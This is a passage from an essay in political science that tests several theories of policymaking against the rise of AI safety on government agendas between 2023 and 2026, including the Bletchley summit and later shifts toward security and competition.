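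Lundgren and colleagues measured how smoothly five international organisations shifted their attention between topics. They calculated the yearly percentage change in each topic's share of an organisation's decisions. A topic that grew from 2 to 6 per cent would score +200 per cent, and one that disappeared would score −100 per cent. A graph of these changes would be a bell curve if organisations adjusted smoothly, but would have a tall peak in the middle and long tails if they mostly stayed the same and occasionally changed sharply.

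A statistic called L-kurtosis measures this. A bell curve scores 0.123. Of the five international organisations, the European Union scored lowest, at 0.228, and the UN highest, at 0.355. Published scores for laws and bills in Denmark, Belgium and the United States range from 0.25 to 0.29, so international organisations do not look very different from national legislatures.

Lundgren and colleagues measured how hard it was for each organisation to make decisions by ranking the organisations on voting rules, membership size and differences among members, then adding up the ranks. The EU's total was 4 and the UN's was 13. The correlation between this total and L-kurtosis was 0.93, but it rests on only five organisations.

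The study is also less informative about AI than its size suggests. The researchers tracked only the five largest topics in each organisation and grouped the rest as "Other", to avoid exaggerating jumps in small topics. Science and technology accounted for 2 per cent of UN resolutions, so AI would have been counted under "Other". The test therefore shows how established subjects gain and lose attention, but little about how a new one reaches the agenda. The researchers also checked their computer's sorting by hand for every organisation except the UN, which supplied more than half of the texts.

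For AI, the theory predicts a long period of neglect and then a jump, which comes first where decisions are easiest. That is roughly what happened. The G7 and a group of 28 countries chosen by Britain acted in 2023, while the UN's 193 members took until 2025 to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. But a jump in 2021 or 2027 would have fitted the theory just as well.

### Securitisation

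Securitisation theory describes what happens when somebody calls a subject a matter of survival. The best-known account is a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. A person with authority declares that a country, or something else people value, will not survive unless leaders act. This declaration is only a "securitising move" until the audience agrees with it. Leaders can then justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as emergency powers.

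The statement on extinction looks like a clear example of such a move, since it ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis and colleagues, who are sceptical of the subject, argue that doomsday scenarios attract attention partly because they imply that time to act is running out. But hardly any exceptional measures followed. No government stopped companies from training large models. Biden used an old law on industry to make developers report their largest training runs, which is probably the closest any government came. At Bletchley, diplomats left the word "extinction" out of the declaration and companies agreed to voluntary tests.

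Securitisation theory does not explain the timing very well either, since Stephen Hawking had named the same threat in 2014. Scholars of securitisation accept that circumstances and the speaker's standing affect whether people listen. But for AI, those factors were the public release of powerful models and the warnings of people like Geoffrey Hinton, both of which Kingdon's model already includes.

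Securitisation is more useful for understanding what came next, such as the British institute's change of name from "safety" to "security". Governments are used to protecting their citizens from enemies, and they seem to recognise that kind of threat more readily than the threat of a machine that nobody can control. Similarly, Jakobsson found that climate migration got their attention as a danger to international stability.

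### Advocacy coalitions

Sabatier developed his own theory, the advocacy coalition framework, with Hank Jenkins-Smith. A coalition is a group of officials, researchers, campaigners and others who share basic beliefs about a subject and work together for a decade or more. Its members compromise on details but rarely give up their core beliefs. Major policy changes usually follow a shock, such as an election or a disaster, that makes one coalition stronger than another. Coalitions can also learn from experience, or negotiate when none of them can win.

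AI arguably has three coalitions: one concerned about catastrophe, one concerned about present harms, and one that wants rapid development with few restrictions. On this account, ChatGPT strengthened the first coalition in 2023 by bringing it public attention and new allies. Donald Trump's election then gave the third control of the White House. Voluntary testing was a compromise that the first and third could both accept. This explains the change in American policy in 2025 well. It also treats opponents as people with a programme of their own, whereas in Kingdon's model they can seem like mere unfavourable conditions in the politics stream.

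The coalition worried about catastrophe was oddly loose, however. Its members agreed about the danger, but in late 2022 they still had no clear favourite among dozens of possible policies. Hinton also fits poorly with a theory in which core beliefs are stable, because he came to regret part of his life's work. Ian Hogarth's move from the pause letter to the taskforce is easier to explain, since it might only have been a compromise on method.

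Treating the two theories as rivals may be a mistake. Howlett (2016) argues that neither can explain all of policymaking and that scholars should try to reconcile them. Mukherjee and Howlett place advocacy coalitions inside Kingdon's model, as the people who fight in the politics stream over which proposal to adopt. DeLeo and colleagues found that 73 of the 334 recent applications of the multiple streams model already combined it with another theory of policymaking.

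### Were governments and companies just pursuing their interests?

The simplest rival explanation is that governments and companies did what suited them. The United States wanted to stay ahead, China wanted a say in the rules, and Britain wanted influence after Brexit. Companies wanted rules they could accept. This easily explains why the results of Bletchley were voluntary and why most governments saw R1 as a reason to compete.

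Interests explain the timing less well. Britain already wanted influence in 2021 and the United States already wanted to lead, so those aims cannot explain a later change. The companies' interests did change, because ChatGPT made AI much more valuable. But in March 2023 the British government was offering them light regulation and no new law, which is presumably what a company would want, so it is not obvious why their executives would then go to Downing Street to discuss existential threats. They may plausibly have expected public alarm to lead to regulation and hoped to influence it, but in that case the alarm came first, and something other than the companies' interests has to explain it.

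Interests are also as easy to find after the event as streams are, and they explain little if they can fit opposite positions. An analyst can say that a company supports regulation to keep out smaller rivals, or that it opposes regulation to save money. Bareis and colleagues suggest that JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Yet Vance played down safety at the Paris summit, and the same ties could explain that too.

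The leading AI companies split over the Paris Call in 2026, which a theory that treats "the industry" as a single actor cannot explain. A better version would state each company's interests in advance and use them to predict which companies would disagree.

### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | Why 2023? | Why was the result voluntary? | Why did the emphasis shift later? |
|---|---|---|---|
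| Multiple streams | Good: visible advances, new warnings and a willing leader came together | Fair: few stronger proposals were ready or acceptable | Good on the fading and return, weaker on the turn to competition |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Partial: expects a jump, but not in any particular year | Weak: obstacles to agreement could also produce no result | Weak: does not predict the direction |
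| Securitisation | Weak: the same threat had been named since 2014 | Poor: acceptance should have led to exceptional measures | Good on the move from safety to national security |
| Advocacy coalitions | Fair: a shock strengthened one side | Fair: a compromise between coalitions | Good on the United States, weaker on France |
| State and company interests | Weak: most of the interests were older | Good: it cost the participants little | Good on 2025, less clear on 2026 |

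The multiple streams model explains the timing best, though it has an unfair advantage because it includes more causes than the other theories. The explanation based on interests better accounts for why the result was voluntary. It would also have predicted that the United States and China would talk about the risk more readily than they would accept joint duties, so that prediction's success is not evidence for Kingdon's model in particular.

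### What evidence would separate them?

Officials' papers from the first half of 2023 would probably help most. Kingdon assumes policymakers often do not know what they want until late in the process, whereas an explanation based on interests assumes they do. If ministers' aims were the same in January as in June and only the presentation changed, interests would look like the better explanation. If ministers were undecided and changed course after officials told them about GPT-4 and the pause letter, that would support Kingdon. Drafts of the joint statement of 24 May would be especially useful because they might show whether the government or the companies first suggested mentioning existential threats, and who proposed voluntary measures.

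The same files could test securitisation. If ministers accepted that AI threatened human survival, the files should show that someone asked government lawyers about compulsory powers, such as the power to stop a training run. If nobody asked, the language of survival probably helped to publicise the summit without changing what ministers thought they were entitled to do.

Researchers can test the other two theories without secret papers. For advocacy coalitions, they could follow the same few hundred people through speeches, consultation responses and open letters from 2016 to 2026 to see whether their beliefs and alliances stayed the same. For punctuated equilibrium, they could extend the data of Lundgren and colleagues beyond 2015 and give AI a category of its own. Evidence that attention to AI grew steadily, or that the organisations where decisions are hardest acted first, would count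 against punctuated equilibrium.

The British papers may take longer. Government files normally reach the National Archives after about 20 years, which means the early 2040s, though freedom of information requests could get some released sooner. The companies have no obligation to release their files.
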